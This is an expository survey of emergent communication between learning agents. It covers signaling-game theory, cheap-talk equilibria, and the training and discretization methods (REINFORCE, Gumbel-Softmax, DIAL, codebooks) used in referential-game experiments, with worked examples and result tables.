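The success rate of such a code is the number of groups divided by the number of states. If four states share a signal, for example, the receiver guesses right a quarter of the time when it gets that signal, however it divides its guesses among them. With two states and two signals, only the signaling systems meet the condition, which is why the two-state case turns out so well. With three states and three signals, the states can also form two groups, which gives Barrett's success rate of 2/3.

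The theorem does not give the probability of each outcome, so simulations are still needed to estimate it. Barrett counted a run as a failure if its success rate was below 80% after a million rounds. By that standard, 9.6% of runs with three states failed, and 21.9% with four. With eight states, 59.4% of runs ended with a success rate below 87.5%. In the failed runs with four states, the success rate always approached 3/4. Barrett was surprised that none approached 1/2, and conjectured that urn learners with enough signals never settle below that rate. The later theorem contradicts the conjecture. With five states and five signals, four states can share one signal while the other four signals all stand for the fifth, which gives a success rate of 2/5, though such codes are probably rare.

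Signaling systems are even harder to reach when the states are not equally likely. When Barrett's three states had probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80%, none of 100 runs reached a signaling system. Most runs ended with a success rate of 90%. The rest ended with 80%, which a receiver could achieve by always choosing the act for the common state. A high success rate may therefore be weak evidence of communication when some states are much more common than others.

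### Evolving populations

Natural selection leads to similar traps. Huttegger studied a very large population in which each individual has a fixed strategy and plays sender and receiver equally often. Under the replicator dynamics, a standard model of selection, the share $x_i$ of the population using strategy $i$ changes at the rate

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i(\pi_i - \bar{\pi}),$$

where $\pi_i$ is that strategy's average payoff and $\bar{\pi}$ is the average for the whole population. Strategies that do better than average spread, either because successful individuals have more offspring or because others imitate them.

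With two equally likely states, almost every starting population develops a signaling system. If one state is more common, a substantial share of starting populations instead end up always choosing the act for that state, since communication adds little when, for example, one act is right 90% of the time. With three or more states, some populations get stuck in partial pooling regardless of the states' probabilities. These results assume equal numbers of states, signals and acts, a practically infinite population, and no mutation.

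Pawlowitsch (2006), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language*, allowed any number of signals but assumed that all states are equally likely and that no signal lowers fitness more than another. The codes that can withstand selection are much like those in which urn learners get stuck. Two states may share a signal, or two signals may stand for one state, but two signals can't both stand for the same two states. A signal also can't go unused while there is a state the receiver never infers, because a mutant could start using the signal for that state. Selection and urn learning are very different processes but have nearly the same traps, which suggests that the traps arise because both processes reward what already works.

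Populations can escape partial pooling, however. Huttegger points out that the strategies in a partially pooling population all do equally well, so chance can shift their proportions until a signaling system can invade. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* describes earlier simulations in which children learned signals from their parents, and copying errors moved populations out of partial pooling.

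Small changes to urn learning can also help. In Barrett's simulations with three states, adding one extra signal cut the failure rate from 12% to 1.5%. With four states, removing a ball after each failure raised the share of successful runs from 78% to 99%, but removing two balls lowered it to 76%. With eight states, a penalty as large as the reward did more harm than good, but a penalty half that size worked well.

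Shearer (2025), in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, traces the problem to the sender's urns. The sender consults only the urn for the current state, so it has no information about whether another state already uses the same signal. In Shearer's alternative, the sender has an urn for each signal, filled with balls that represent states. It goes through the signals in a fixed order, draws a ball from each urn, and sends the first signal whose ball matches the current state. If none matches, it stays silent. The receiver chooses among acts in the same way. Shearer proved that these players reach a signaling system with probability 1 whenever there are as many signals as states, however unequal the states' probabilities. Partial pooling is an equilibrium of the game once there are three or more states, signals and acts, but whether players get stuck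 in it depends on how they learn. The improvement depends on a fixed order of consideration and the option of doing nothing, neither of which is part of Lewis's game.

### When interests diverge

So far the players have wanted the same thing. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked what a sender will reveal when its interests differ slightly from the receiver's. In the standard example, the state $m$ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and only the sender sees it. The receiver chooses a number $y$ and loses $(y - m)^2$, so it wants $y$ to equal $m$. The sender loses $(y - m - b)^2$, so it wants $y$ to equal $m + b$, where $b$ is the sender's bias. Messages are cheap talk, meaning that they don't directly affect either player's loss.

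When $b = 0.1$, the sender can't just report the truth, because if the receiver believed every report, the sender would do better by adding 0.1 to each one. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the sender in effect divides the range of states into intervals and reveals only which interval the state is in.

Suppose there are two intervals that meet at a cut $a$. On hearing "low", the receiver does best to choose the middle of the lower interval, $a/2$, and on hearing "high" it chooses $(1 + a)/2$. A sender whose state is exactly at the cut must be indifferent between the two messages, so the number it would like best, $a + b$, must lie halfway between the receiver's two choices:

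$$a + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{2} + \frac{1+a}{2}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{1}{2} - 2b = 0.3.$$

The receiver chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A sender at 0.3 wants the receiver to choose 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both of those choices. The "high" message is vaguer because the sender is always tempted to exaggerate and the receiver has to discount for it.

With more intervals, by the same reasoning, each one is $4b$ longer than the one below it. For $N$ intervals to fit between 0 and 1, $2N(N-1)b$ must be less than 1. With $b = 0.1$, this is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so at most two fit. Even if the channel had a thousand symbols, they would have at most two distinct effects in equilibrium. At $b = 0.01$, up to seven intervals fit, and once $b$ reaches 0.25, the sender can convey nothing.

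Both players would do better on average if the sender could commit to telling the truth. The receiver's average loss is about 0.083 with no information, 0.031 with two intervals and zero with the truth. The sender's average loss is 0.01 higher in each case. Pooling in Lewis's game also leaves both players worse off than necessary, but they could fix this by changing strategy together and would then have no reason to change back. In this game, the sender's bias would give it a reason to break any agreement to tell the truth.

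Signaling theory predicts that agents will convey less as their interests diverge. Crawford and Sobel showed this under some assumptions, including that the players coordinate on the equilibrium with the most intervals. The players may not do so, because ignoring all messages is always an equilibrium too. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that interval equilibria exist, but they also supplied a correct proof.

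The model also shows one way a discrete code could arise from a continuous range. The experiment by Lan and colleagues left this question open because its content was already discrete. In this model, the code is discrete only because the players' interests conflict. If $b$ is zero and the channel is fine enough, the players can convey the exact state.

These predictions concern equilibria, which agents that are still learning or evolving may not have reached. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2014), in *Some dynamics of signaling games*, describe a game with two states in which the receiver wants to match the state but the sender always prefers the same act. In every equilibrium the signals convey nothing. Yet in a model of a small population with rare mutations, individuals signaled perfectly 57% of the time and were in equilibrium only 19% of the time. Both sides do much better with honest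 signals than with uninformative ones, and the sender gains only a little more by cheating, so the population moved into honest signaling more easily than out of it. The effect fades as the population grows. Informative messages between agents with conflicting interests, such as trained agents that bargain, would therefore refute Crawford and Sobel only if the agents had also stopped changing.

### What the models leave out

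Skyrms takes the results for aligned interests as support for an idea he credits to Democritus, that signals are conventional and arise by chance. The players need no prior language, intentions or knowledge of each other, which is why Skyrms applies the same theory to bacteria and monkeys. This is a convincing answer to Quine, at least for simple signals. Arbitrary signals can acquire meaning through feedback alone, and the two-state theorem proves it for one learning rule.

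The basic models explain much less than a language, though. Their sender receives the state already identified, whereas the sender in a neural referential game receives an image and has to learn which differences matter. Each signal is a single symbol, which rules out compositionality. Some extensions address this. Barrett modeled a code in which the order of the terms carries meaning, and Skyrms treats the invention of new signals and their combination into complex ones as later stages of the same process. *Maynard Smith revisited* notes a further restriction in selection models, which is that the replicator dynamics can only select from strategies that the modeler listed at the start.

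The theory and the experiments differ most in their learning rules. In signaling theory, "reinforcement learning" means the urn scheme, a rule from psychology, or something close to it. When an urn sender succeeds in one state, its urns for the other states don't change. A neural network uses the same weights for every input, so gradient-based training on a picture of a dog also changes how the sender responds to wolves. The urn theorems don't cover this effect, which could help agents extend a code to things they have never seen or make them confuse things they had learned to tell apart.

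## How agents learn to send discrete messages

While an urn learner changes its behavior by adding a ball, a neural network does so by changing its weights, the numbers that determine its output, usually through gradient descent. The training program works out how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Backpropagation makes this calculation practical by working backwards from the output, one layer at a time. It can't carry the calculation through a discrete message, and most of the methods below work around this problem.

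### Two obstacles and a moving partner

Suppose a sender scores symbol 6 at 1.2 and symbol 7 at 1.5, and sends the symbol with the higher score. A slight change in its weights might raise symbol 7's score to 1.51, but the sender still sends symbol 7 and the receiver's error stays the same. The gradient of that error with respect to the sender's weights is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it gives no direction for adjusting them. Drawing the symbol at random doesn't help, because a tiny change in the probabilities nearly always leaves the drawn symbol unchanged.

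The other obstacle would remain even if gradients could pass through the messages, because a useful message brings no reward until the receiver can interpret it. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) point out that in some tasks a slightly informative sender still gives the receiver no reason to stop ignoring it. Suppose one act is right in a common state that occurs 90% of the time, and another is right in a rare state that occurs the other 10%. The sender has begun to use symbol B slightly more often in the rare state (60% of the time) than in the common one (40%). After B, the probability of the rare state is still only 14%, so the receiver should keep ignoring the message. B would have to be more than nine times as likely in the rare state as in the common one before it was worth acting on. Researchers often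 reward agents for random behavior to encourage exploration, but this can make the problem worse by pushing the sender back toward noise.

Each agent learns while its partner is also learning, so what it has learned can become outdated. A receiver may have just learned that symbol 7 means a car when the sender, after a few unlucky rounds, starts using it for trucks. Urn learners suffer less from this over time, because each new ball matters less in a fuller urn, but a network with a constant step size can keep shifting. Foerster and colleagues had to turn off experience replay, a standard technique in which an agent retrains on stored rounds, because old rounds can teach an agent to expect behavior that its partner has since changed.

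### REINFORCE

The simplest way around the blocked gradient is to do without it. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, treats the message as an action and makes it more likely if the round went well. After the sender observes $o$, sends message $m$ and earns reward $R$, its weights $\theta$ change as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid o).$$

The last factor is the direction that makes the message just sent more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. With the optional baseline $b$, often the average of recent rewards, a reward below $b$ makes the message less likely.

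Take a sender with three symbols whose probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. It happens to send the second, the receiver picks the right picture, and the reward is 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and no baseline, the sender's scores for the three symbols change by

$$0.5 \times (-0.7,\ 1 - 0.2,\ -0.1) = (-0.35,\ 0.40,\ -0.05),$$

and the probabilities become about 0.56, 0.34 and 0.11. Had the round failed, nothing would have changed. With a baseline of 0.5, a failure would have lowered the second symbol's probability to about 0.15.

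These steps point in the right direction on average, but any single step may not. If the receiver guesses between two pictures, a meaningless symbol earns a reward half the time. In a message of four symbols, all four get the same credit, even if only one helped. The sender therefore needs many rounds to distinguish messages that help from those rewarded by chance.

When agents are trained with REINFORCE, only the sender has to use it. The receiver can learn by ordinary backpropagation, since nothing blocks the gradient inside its network. *EGG* (2019), a software toolkit for these experiments, offers this hybrid. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues compared a similar hybrid with the two standard methods and found that the hybrid converged fastest and most reliably. Their main results also appeared with the other methods when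 those worked.

Of these methods, REINFORCE keeps the agents most separate, because no gradient crosses the channel. The hybrid keeps them slightly less separate, because the sender's reward is often the receiver's error, which depends on the receiver's confidence as well as whether it was right. A receiver that gives the correct picture a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% both succeed, but their errors on the usual logarithmic scale are 0.67 and 0.01. The sender therefore gets information about the receiver's internal state that success alone would not reveal.

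### The Gumbel-Softmax relaxation

The main alternative replaces the symbol, during training, with a blend of symbols that a gradient can pass through. Two groups published the technique in 2016. It starts from an exact way of drawing a symbol at random. For each symbol $i$ with probability $p_i$, draw a number $u_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1, compute the noise $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$, and pick the symbol with the largest $\log p_i + g_i$. This picks each symbol with exactly the probability $p_i$. The relaxation then replaces "pick the largest" with a smooth formula:

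$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

The result is a list of shares that add up to 1, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly they are spread. Suppose the probabilities are again (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the noise is (0.2, 1.0, −0.3). Adding the noise to the log probabilities gives about −0.16, −0.61 and −2.60, so the first symbol gets the largest share. At temperature 1 the message is about (0.58, 0.37, 0.05), and at temperature 0.1 it is about (0.99, 0.01, 0.00), which is close to a single discrete symbol.

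A lower temperature makes the messages closer to discrete but the gradient less useful. In this example, the first symbol's share changes with its score at a rate of 0.24 at temperature 1 and 0.11 at temperature 0.1. At 0.01 the rate is practically zero, so the agent again has almost no gradient to learn from, as with fully discrete messages.

Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, kept the temperature at 1 throughout training and switched to real symbols for testing. This switch can reduce communication success, because a blended message such as (0.58, 0.37, 0.05) carries more information than a single symbol, and a receiver may come to rely on the extra information. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, found that communication success fell by up to 20% when agents trained on blends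 had to use symbols.

The straight-through version avoids the mismatch because the receiver only ever sees symbols. In the forward pass, the receiver gets the winning symbol, here (1, 0, 0). In the backward pass, the training program calculates the gradient as if the message had been the blend, which makes the gradient slightly wrong. *Emergent Quantized Communication* (Carmeli et al., 2022) reports that Havrylov and Titov found that Gumbel-Softmax learned much faster than reinforcement learning and led to more effective codes, and that the method has since become the default.

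Both versions weaken the claim that independent agents developed the code. The gradient that reaches the sender depends on the receiver's weights, so it indicates how to change each part of the message to suit that receiver. Success with either version shows that training can find a discrete code for the task, but not that two separate learners would have found it.

### RIAL and DIAL

In a 2016 paper, Foerster and colleagues compared learning with and without shared gradients. In Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning (RIAL), each agent uses deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the total future reward from each possible choice. The agent estimates the rewards for environment actions and messages separately. It normally picks the action and the message with the highest estimates, but chooses at random 5% of the time. It learns only from the team's reward.

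In Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning (DIAL), the agents still choose environment actions by Q-learning, but the sender's network outputs a real number $x$ as its message. During training, the channel adds random noise and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\hat{m} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x + n)}}, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

The receiver's error can pass back through this formula to the sender. After training, a threshold replaces the formula, so the message is 1 if $x > 0$ and 0 otherwise.

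Noise makes the switch possible. With $\sigma = 2$, the setting in most of the experiments, noise pushes an output of 0.5 below zero 40% of the time, but an output of 6 only about 0.1% of the time. To communicate reliably, a sender has to send numbers far from zero, which still carry the same message after thresholding. The learned messages split into two groups with noise, but clustered around the middle of the range without it. Foerster and colleagues suggest that this bears on the question of why human language is discrete. The result shows that a noisy channel can make signals discrete when the agents' interests don't conflict, but the researchers chose a noise level that left room for only about one bit, which partly determined the number of groups.

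"Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" (Foerster et al., 2016) first tests agents on a riddle about prisoners. Each day a warden picks one prisoner at random and takes them to a room with a light switch. The prisoner sees the switch, can flip it, and can announce that everyone has now visited the room. The reward is 1 if the announcement is true, −1 if it is false, and 0 if time runs out first. The switch carries a one-bit message to the next prisoner who enters. By the paper's formula, a single agent has $4^{1{,}092}$ possible policies with three prisoners and six days, and $4^{88{,}572}$ with four prisoners and ten days.

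Each method came in two versions: one with a separate network for each agent, and one with parameter sharing, in which each agent uses a copy of a single network and receives its own number as an extra input. With three prisoners, all four combinations found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes, and DIAL with sharing was the fastest. In one DIAL solution, the next visitor could tell from the position of the switch after the second day whether one or two prisoners had already been in the room. With four prisoners, DIAL with sharing again did best, while RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents that couldn't communicate. DIAL with separate networks performed about as well as RIAL.

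The other two tasks used images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. In the color-digit game, each of two players sees a red or green digit and can send one bit. Telling the partner whether the digit is odd or even is worth twice as much as telling it the color. In the multi-step game, each player sends one bit per step and must name the other's digit at the end. Four of each player's bits arrive before they answer, just enough to distinguish ten digits. DIAL with sharing learned a binary code for the digits. RIAL failed to learn the multi-step game, and in the color-digit game it kept switching between mediocre codes.

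Foerster and colleagues explain the difference with a smaller game. Each of two agents sees a random bit, the first sends a message, and the second chooses one of two actions. The reward is 1 or −1, depending on whether the sum of the two bits and the action is even. As long as the second agent ignores the message, every message earns zero on average, so the first agent's Q-values don't favor any message. In DIAL, the gradient in each round also depends on what the second agent saw and did, so the updates don't cancel out.

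The results therefore favor joint training, and agents that share both gradients and weights perform best. Only the experiments with RIAL and separate networks test whether independent learners can invent a code, and there the agents succeeded with three prisoners but failed with four.

### Is DIAL continuous or discrete?

DIAL's agents learn through a continuous channel but exchange only zeros and ones once trained. Surveys tend to classify it by the training channel: Lazaridou and Baroni give DIAL as their example of continuous communication, and *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* discusses DIAL and RIAL under the heading "Continuous versus Discrete". *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* instead sorts methods into "reinforced" and "differentiable", which puts DIAL in the second group regardless of message type. This division is more useful because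 straight-through Gumbel-Softmax sends discrete symbols even during training and still passes gradients between agents.

### Comparing the ways to discretize

These techniques were hard to compare because different groups had tested them on different tasks. *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues, 2022) ran five of the techniques in the same DIAL-style system, with five runs each. A follow-up, *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* (Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues, 2023), repeated the results and added harder tasks.

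Besides Gumbel-Softmax and its straight-through version, one study tested the noisy discretize/regularize unit (DRU) from Foerster and colleagues' DIAL. The plain straight-through estimator rounds the sender's output to 0 or 1 and calculates the gradient as if there had been no rounding. The straight-through DRU, which the researchers proposed, adds noise and rounds in the forward pass but uses the DRU's smooth gradient in the backward pass.

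In the first three tasks, each agent gets a number, broadcasts a message, and must say whether everyone got the same number. The reward is the number of agents that answer correctly, and guessing earns half the maximum. In the third task, the channel also has a 50% chance of flipping one bit of a message. In the last two tasks, a speaker tells a listener which of three landmarks to move to, and scores closer to zero are better. The final row adds a centralized critic, a network that evaluates all the agents' actions together during training.

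| Task | Straight-through estimator | DRU | Straight-through DRU | Gumbel-Softmax | Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, 4 numbers (maximum 3) | 3.00 | 2.92 | 2.94 | 2.69 | 2.91 |
| 5 agents, 256 numbers (maximum 5) | 4.97 | 4.60 | 4.67 | 4.59 | 4.76 |
| 10 agents, 2 numbers, bit errors (maximum 10) | 5.14 | 9.90 | 9.91 | 9.89 | 9.84 |
| Speaker and listener | −32.2 | −22.3 | −30.0 | −21.5 | −24.2 |
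| Speaker and listener, centralized critic | −23.5 | −13.1 | −13.3 | −14.1 | −15.2 |

The plain straight-through estimator is the only one of the five methods without noise. With 256 numbers, it came close to the maximum after about 5,000 training iterations, while the others began to improve only after 15,000 because their senders first had to learn to produce outputs that outweighed the noise. But when the channel flipped bits, the plain estimator did no better than guessing, while agents trained with the other four methods learned codes that resisted errors. Three bits are enough to protect one, for example by sending 000 or 111 and taking the majority. Vanneste and colleagues suspect that noise, besides pushing outputs away from zero, also helps agents explore possible codes.

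The first paper found no method that was best everywhere, while the second recommends the straight-through DRU as the only method that never failed, mostly because of its results on the added tasks. In one of these, which has several listeners, it scored −19.5, while the ordinary DRU scored −29.3, barely better than the roughly −30 that agents can reach without communicating. The recommendation seems a little generous, because in the simpler speaker-listener task the straight-through DRU came second to last and its scores varied more between runs than any other method's. It is safer to conclude that the choice of method can determine whether a code appears at all, so a failure to communicate in one experiment may be due more to the estimator than to the task.

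All five methods pass gradients between agents, so the comparison can't show which would work best for separate learners.

### Rewards for signaling and listening

Eccles and colleagues wanted to keep the agents separate and addressed the other obstacle, that agents had no reason to start communicating. They gave each agent an extra training objective that it could compute from its own behavior. This objective was based on positive signaling, where messages depend on what the sender observes, and positive listening, where the receiver's behavior depends on the messages.

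The sender's objective builds on the mutual information between its message $m$ and its experience so far, $x$:

$$I(m; x) = H(m) - H(m \mid x).$$

The entropy $H$ measures unpredictability. The difference between the overall entropy of the sender's messages and their entropy within each situation is large when the sender uses all its symbols about equally often overall but chooses predictably in any given situation. Maximizing this difference directly led to poor solutions, so the researchers trained the sender toward high overall entropy and moderate entropy within each situation, typically half the maximum. The receiver's objective rewards a large total difference between its action probabilities with the message and with the message blanked out. If a receiver choosing between left and right goes left 90% of the time with the message and 50% without it, the probabilities of left and right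 each differ by 0.4, for a total of 0.8.

Both objectives are meant to get one agent to start using the channel, so that the other has something to learn from. Neither specifies what a message should mean or which response is right, and most behavior that satisfies them is useless for the task.

In the first test, the sender and receiver each saw a handwritten digit, and the receiver had to name the sum. The sender had 20 symbols, and both agents learned by REINFORCE. Without the extra objectives, none of 50 runs led to useful communication, and the reward stayed at 0.1, which the receiver can earn by guessing the sender's digit. The success rate was 88% with the listening objective, 98% with the signaling objective, and 100% with both.

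The second test, Treasure Hunt, took place in a grid of tunnels. One agent could find the treasure but not reach it, and the other could reach it but needed a long search to find it. The finder could send one of five symbols at each step. Eccles and colleagues counted a run as good if its reward was above 13, the highest reward in 50 runs without a communication channel.

| Extra objective | Good runs | Average final reward |
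|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening | 64% | 13.94 |
| Signaling | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 94% | 15.14 |

Even in the good runs, the agents often learned only a crude code. In a typical run, the finder went to the rightmost tunnel and reported only whether the treasure was there. The messages still affected the collector. When the researchers overrode the channel with the symbol for that tunnel, the collector reached it in 36 steps on average instead of 101.

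No gradient passes between these agents, so the objection to Gumbel-Softmax and DIAL doesn't apply. But the designers rewarded the agents for sending informative messages and for reacting to them, so the experiments can't show that a shared task is enough to make independent agents communicate. In the digit task, the runs without these extra objectives suggest that the shared task wasn't enough. *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) extends the signaling objective to messages made of real numbers.

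### Learned symbols and codebooks

In most of these systems, a symbol enters the receiver's network as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1, such as (0, 1, 0), so all symbols are equally different from one another. In *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021) instead gave each symbol a learned vector. The sender picks a symbol using straight-through Gumbel-Softmax and sends the corresponding row of a table of numbers adjusted during training. Symbols for similar things can end up with vectors that are close together, so confusing them does less harm.

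Tucker and colleagues compared learned symbols with one-hot symbols in a game where a speaker directs a listener to one of nine fixed points, and scores closer to zero are better. On a noisy nine-number channel, learned symbols scored −100 and one-hot symbols −132. Without noise the scores were −65 and −66, so the advantage came from resistance to noise. Learned symbols also scored better on a noiseless three-number channel, −60 against −96, but that comparison was uneven because three numbers allow only three one-hot symbols for the nine points, while the learned table had nine rows. Tucker and colleagues describe their agents as having no access to each other's weights or gradients. However, they trained them with MADDPG, an algorithm with a centralized critic. Eccles and colleagues reject this approach as a violation of independence because agents use one another's information during training.

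In vector quantization, the sender's network outputs a vector, and the system sends the number of the nearest vector in a learned list, the codebook. If the codebook contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the sender outputs (0.6, 0.3), the squared distances are 0.25, 0.85 and 2.65, so the system sends symbol 1. A commitment loss, here 0.25, pulls future outputs closer to the chosen entry. The backward pass skips the choice and copies the gradient unchanged from the codebook vector to the sender's output. If the receiver gets that vector and the gradient comes from the receiver's error, the agents are no more separate during training than with Gumbel-Softmax.

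Some recent methods use codebooks. *CtD* (2026) aims for compositional messages and builds each one from the several codebook vectors most similar to the sender's output. It contrasts this with VQ-VIB, a 2022 method from Tucker's group that splits the output into segments and matches each one separately. *VQEL* (Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) still describes REINFORCE and Gumbel-Softmax as the usual choices, and compares both with a codebook method that keeps gradients inside a single agent.

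In their method, the sender first plays a referential game with itself. It describes an object in codebook vectors, then tries to identify the object from that description alone. Since one agent plays both parts, gradients can flow between them. The sender is then paired with a receiver, sends it only symbol numbers, and learns by REINFORCE. Messages had four symbols from a vocabulary of ten, and at test time the receiver chose among 100 candidates. The table shows the share of correct choices.

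| Data | REINFORCE | Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax | Self-play, then REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract objects with four attributes | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Colored shapes, new combinations | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Black-and-white shapes | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Faces | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

REINFORCE outperformed Gumbel-Softmax on all three sets of images, although researchers usually prefer Gumbel-Softmax. It also did far better than in the digit task of Eccles and colleagues, perhaps because these receivers learned by backpropagation from the correct answer instead of from reward alone. On the abstract objects, its results varied widely between runs. The codebook alone did not solve this problem, since accuracy on these objects fell to 0.28 without self-play. Self-play did not help senders that used Gumbel-Softmax.

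The two agents in this method are independent in the sense that no gradient passes between them. But when Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah froze the sender after self-play and trained only the receiver, accuracy on the abstract objects was 0.85, compared with 0.86 when the sender kept learning. The sender had therefore developed almost all of the code during self-play, before it was paired with the receiver, and the receiver mostly just learned that code.

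## Experiments with one-way description games

Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah tested their training method on a referential game, the most common type of experiment in the field. In each round, one agent sends a description and the other responds once. Because the rounds are so simple, researchers can change one feature of the game at a time and see how the agents' code changes.

### One round of each game

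Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, designed the photograph game described earlier. A round has five steps:

1. The program picks two of 463 everyday concepts, such as cat and apple, and a photograph of each. It marks one photograph as the target.
2. A network that had already learned to recognize objects converts each photograph into a list of 1,000 or 4,096 numbers.
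3. The sender gets both lists, always with the target first, and sends one symbol.
4. The receiver gets the symbol and the two lists in random order. It turns all three into vectors of the same length, measures how well the symbol's vector matches each photograph's, and usually picks the better match.
5. If the receiver picks the target, both agents earn 1. Otherwise both earn 0.

In a reconstruction game, the receiver must work out the sender's input from the message alone, without photographs to choose from. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, the sender gets one of 1,000 inputs and writes a message one symbol at a time until it produces an end marker or reaches the length limit. The receiver reads the whole message and assigns a probability to each of the 1,000 inputs. The error is smaller when the correct input gets a higher probability. If the inputs have properties,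 such as color and shape, the receiver can instead predict each property separately.

How much a sender has to convey in a referential game depends on the candidates. Suppose the sender sees only the target, the $K$ candidates come at random from a very large collection, and the sender has $M$ different messages. It does best to sort the inputs into $M$ groups of equal size, one per message, and the receiver then guesses among the candidates that fit. Their success rate can be at most

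$$\frac{M}{K}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^{K}\right].$$

With ten messages, this is 95% for two candidates but only 8% for 128. Even 1,000 messages allow just 94% for 128 candidates.

A sender that sees the candidates needs far fewer messages. With two photographs, two symbols can be enough, as in the earlier example of comparing brightness. *Context-dependent communication under environmental constraints* (2023) identifies this kind of shared context as one source of ambiguity in language, because the message can leave out information that the situation supplies.

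The similarity of the candidates also matters, because a description that separates a sheep from a truck may not separate it from a goat. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) defines four levels of difficulty based on this similarity. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018) compared two ways of choosing the wrong candidates, called distractors: at random, or from objects that tend to appear in the same scenes as the target. With random distractors and messages of up to five symbols, objects that shared a message had a median similarity of 0.43. The median fell to 0.17 with realistic distractors, because the agents had to tell apart similar things that occur together. The meaning of a message therefore depends partly on which distractors the researchers chose.

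Reconstruction removes that influence. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) proves that in every optimal code for a reconstruction game, inputs with the same message lie close together, while in a referential game they may have nothing in common. The proof assumes that the receiver can learn any mapping, that the sender can produce at least one such code, and that distance between inputs reflects a difference in meaning. The last assumption is doubtful for raw images, where a small shift of the camera changes almost every pixel. In preliminary experiments, *Inductive Bias and Language Expressivity in Emergent Communication* (2020) found that reconstruction led to codes that conveyed more detail, but referential games led to more compositional ones.

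### Do symbols name concepts?

Lazaridou and colleagues compared two sender designs. The "informed" sender combined the two photographs feature by feature before choosing a symbol, while the "agnostic" sender passed them through a general-purpose network. The best informed sender succeeded in 100% of test rounds using 58 of its 100 symbols, and agnostic senders succeeded in 99% using two.

To check whether symbols stood for kinds of things, the researchers grouped the concepts by the symbol the sender used most often for them. They then calculated purity, the share of concepts that belonged to the most common category in their group, using 20 categories such as mammals and weapons. The sender with 58 symbols scored 46%, 27 percentage points above chance. An agnostic sender scored 21%, 15 points above chance, and its two symbols seemed to mean roughly "living" and "non-living".

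By the formula above, a sender that chooses between two symbols based only on the target can succeed in at most 75% of rounds, because two random photographs often get the same symbol. The sender reached 99%, so it must also have taken the other photograph into account. The same applies to informed senders with a ten-symbol vocabulary, which succeeded in 100% of rounds, when symbols based only on the target would have allowed about 95%.

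The researchers also tried a version in which the agents saw different photographs of the same two concepts, so they could no longer rely on the details of a particular picture. If the target was a dog, for example, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. The table compares the two versions for senders with the 4,096-number input.

| Sender | Vocabulary | Photographs | Symbols used | Success | Purity | Points above chance |
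|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 100 | same | 38 | 100% | 41% | 23 |
| Informed | 100 | different | 43 | 100% | 45% | 21 |
| Informed | 10 | same | 10 | 100% | 32% | 17 |
| Informed | 10 | different | 10 | 100% | 37% | 19 |
| Agnostic | 100 | same | 2 | 99% | 19% | 15 |
| Agnostic | 100 | different | 2 | 92% | 23% | 7 |
| Agnostic | 10 | same | 2 | 99% | 21% | 15 |
| Agnostic | 10 | different | 3 | 98% | 28% | 12 |

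Lazaridou and colleagues point to the small rise in purity as a sign of more general meanings, but the evidence is weak because the margin over chance rose in only one of the four comparisons.

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated both versions with informed senders and 100 sets of random starting weights. They then tested the best agents from each version on pairs of random number lists that depicted nothing. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

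| Trained on | Tested on same photographs | Tested on different photographs | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

In more than 99% of the noise pairs, the sender's preferred symbol changed when the researchers made the other list the target. The symbols therefore described how the target differed from its alternative. They could not have named something in the target, because the noise contained nothing to name.

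The researchers also looked at which photographs the agents' networks treated as similar, and found that the agents had come to agree with each other by moving away from human categories. In the same-photograph version, the similarities in the sender's network correlated at 0.98 with those in the receiver's, but at only 0.33 with those in the input, which came from a network trained to recognize objects. The similarity between two pictures of avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the sender's network, while the similarity between a cabin and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

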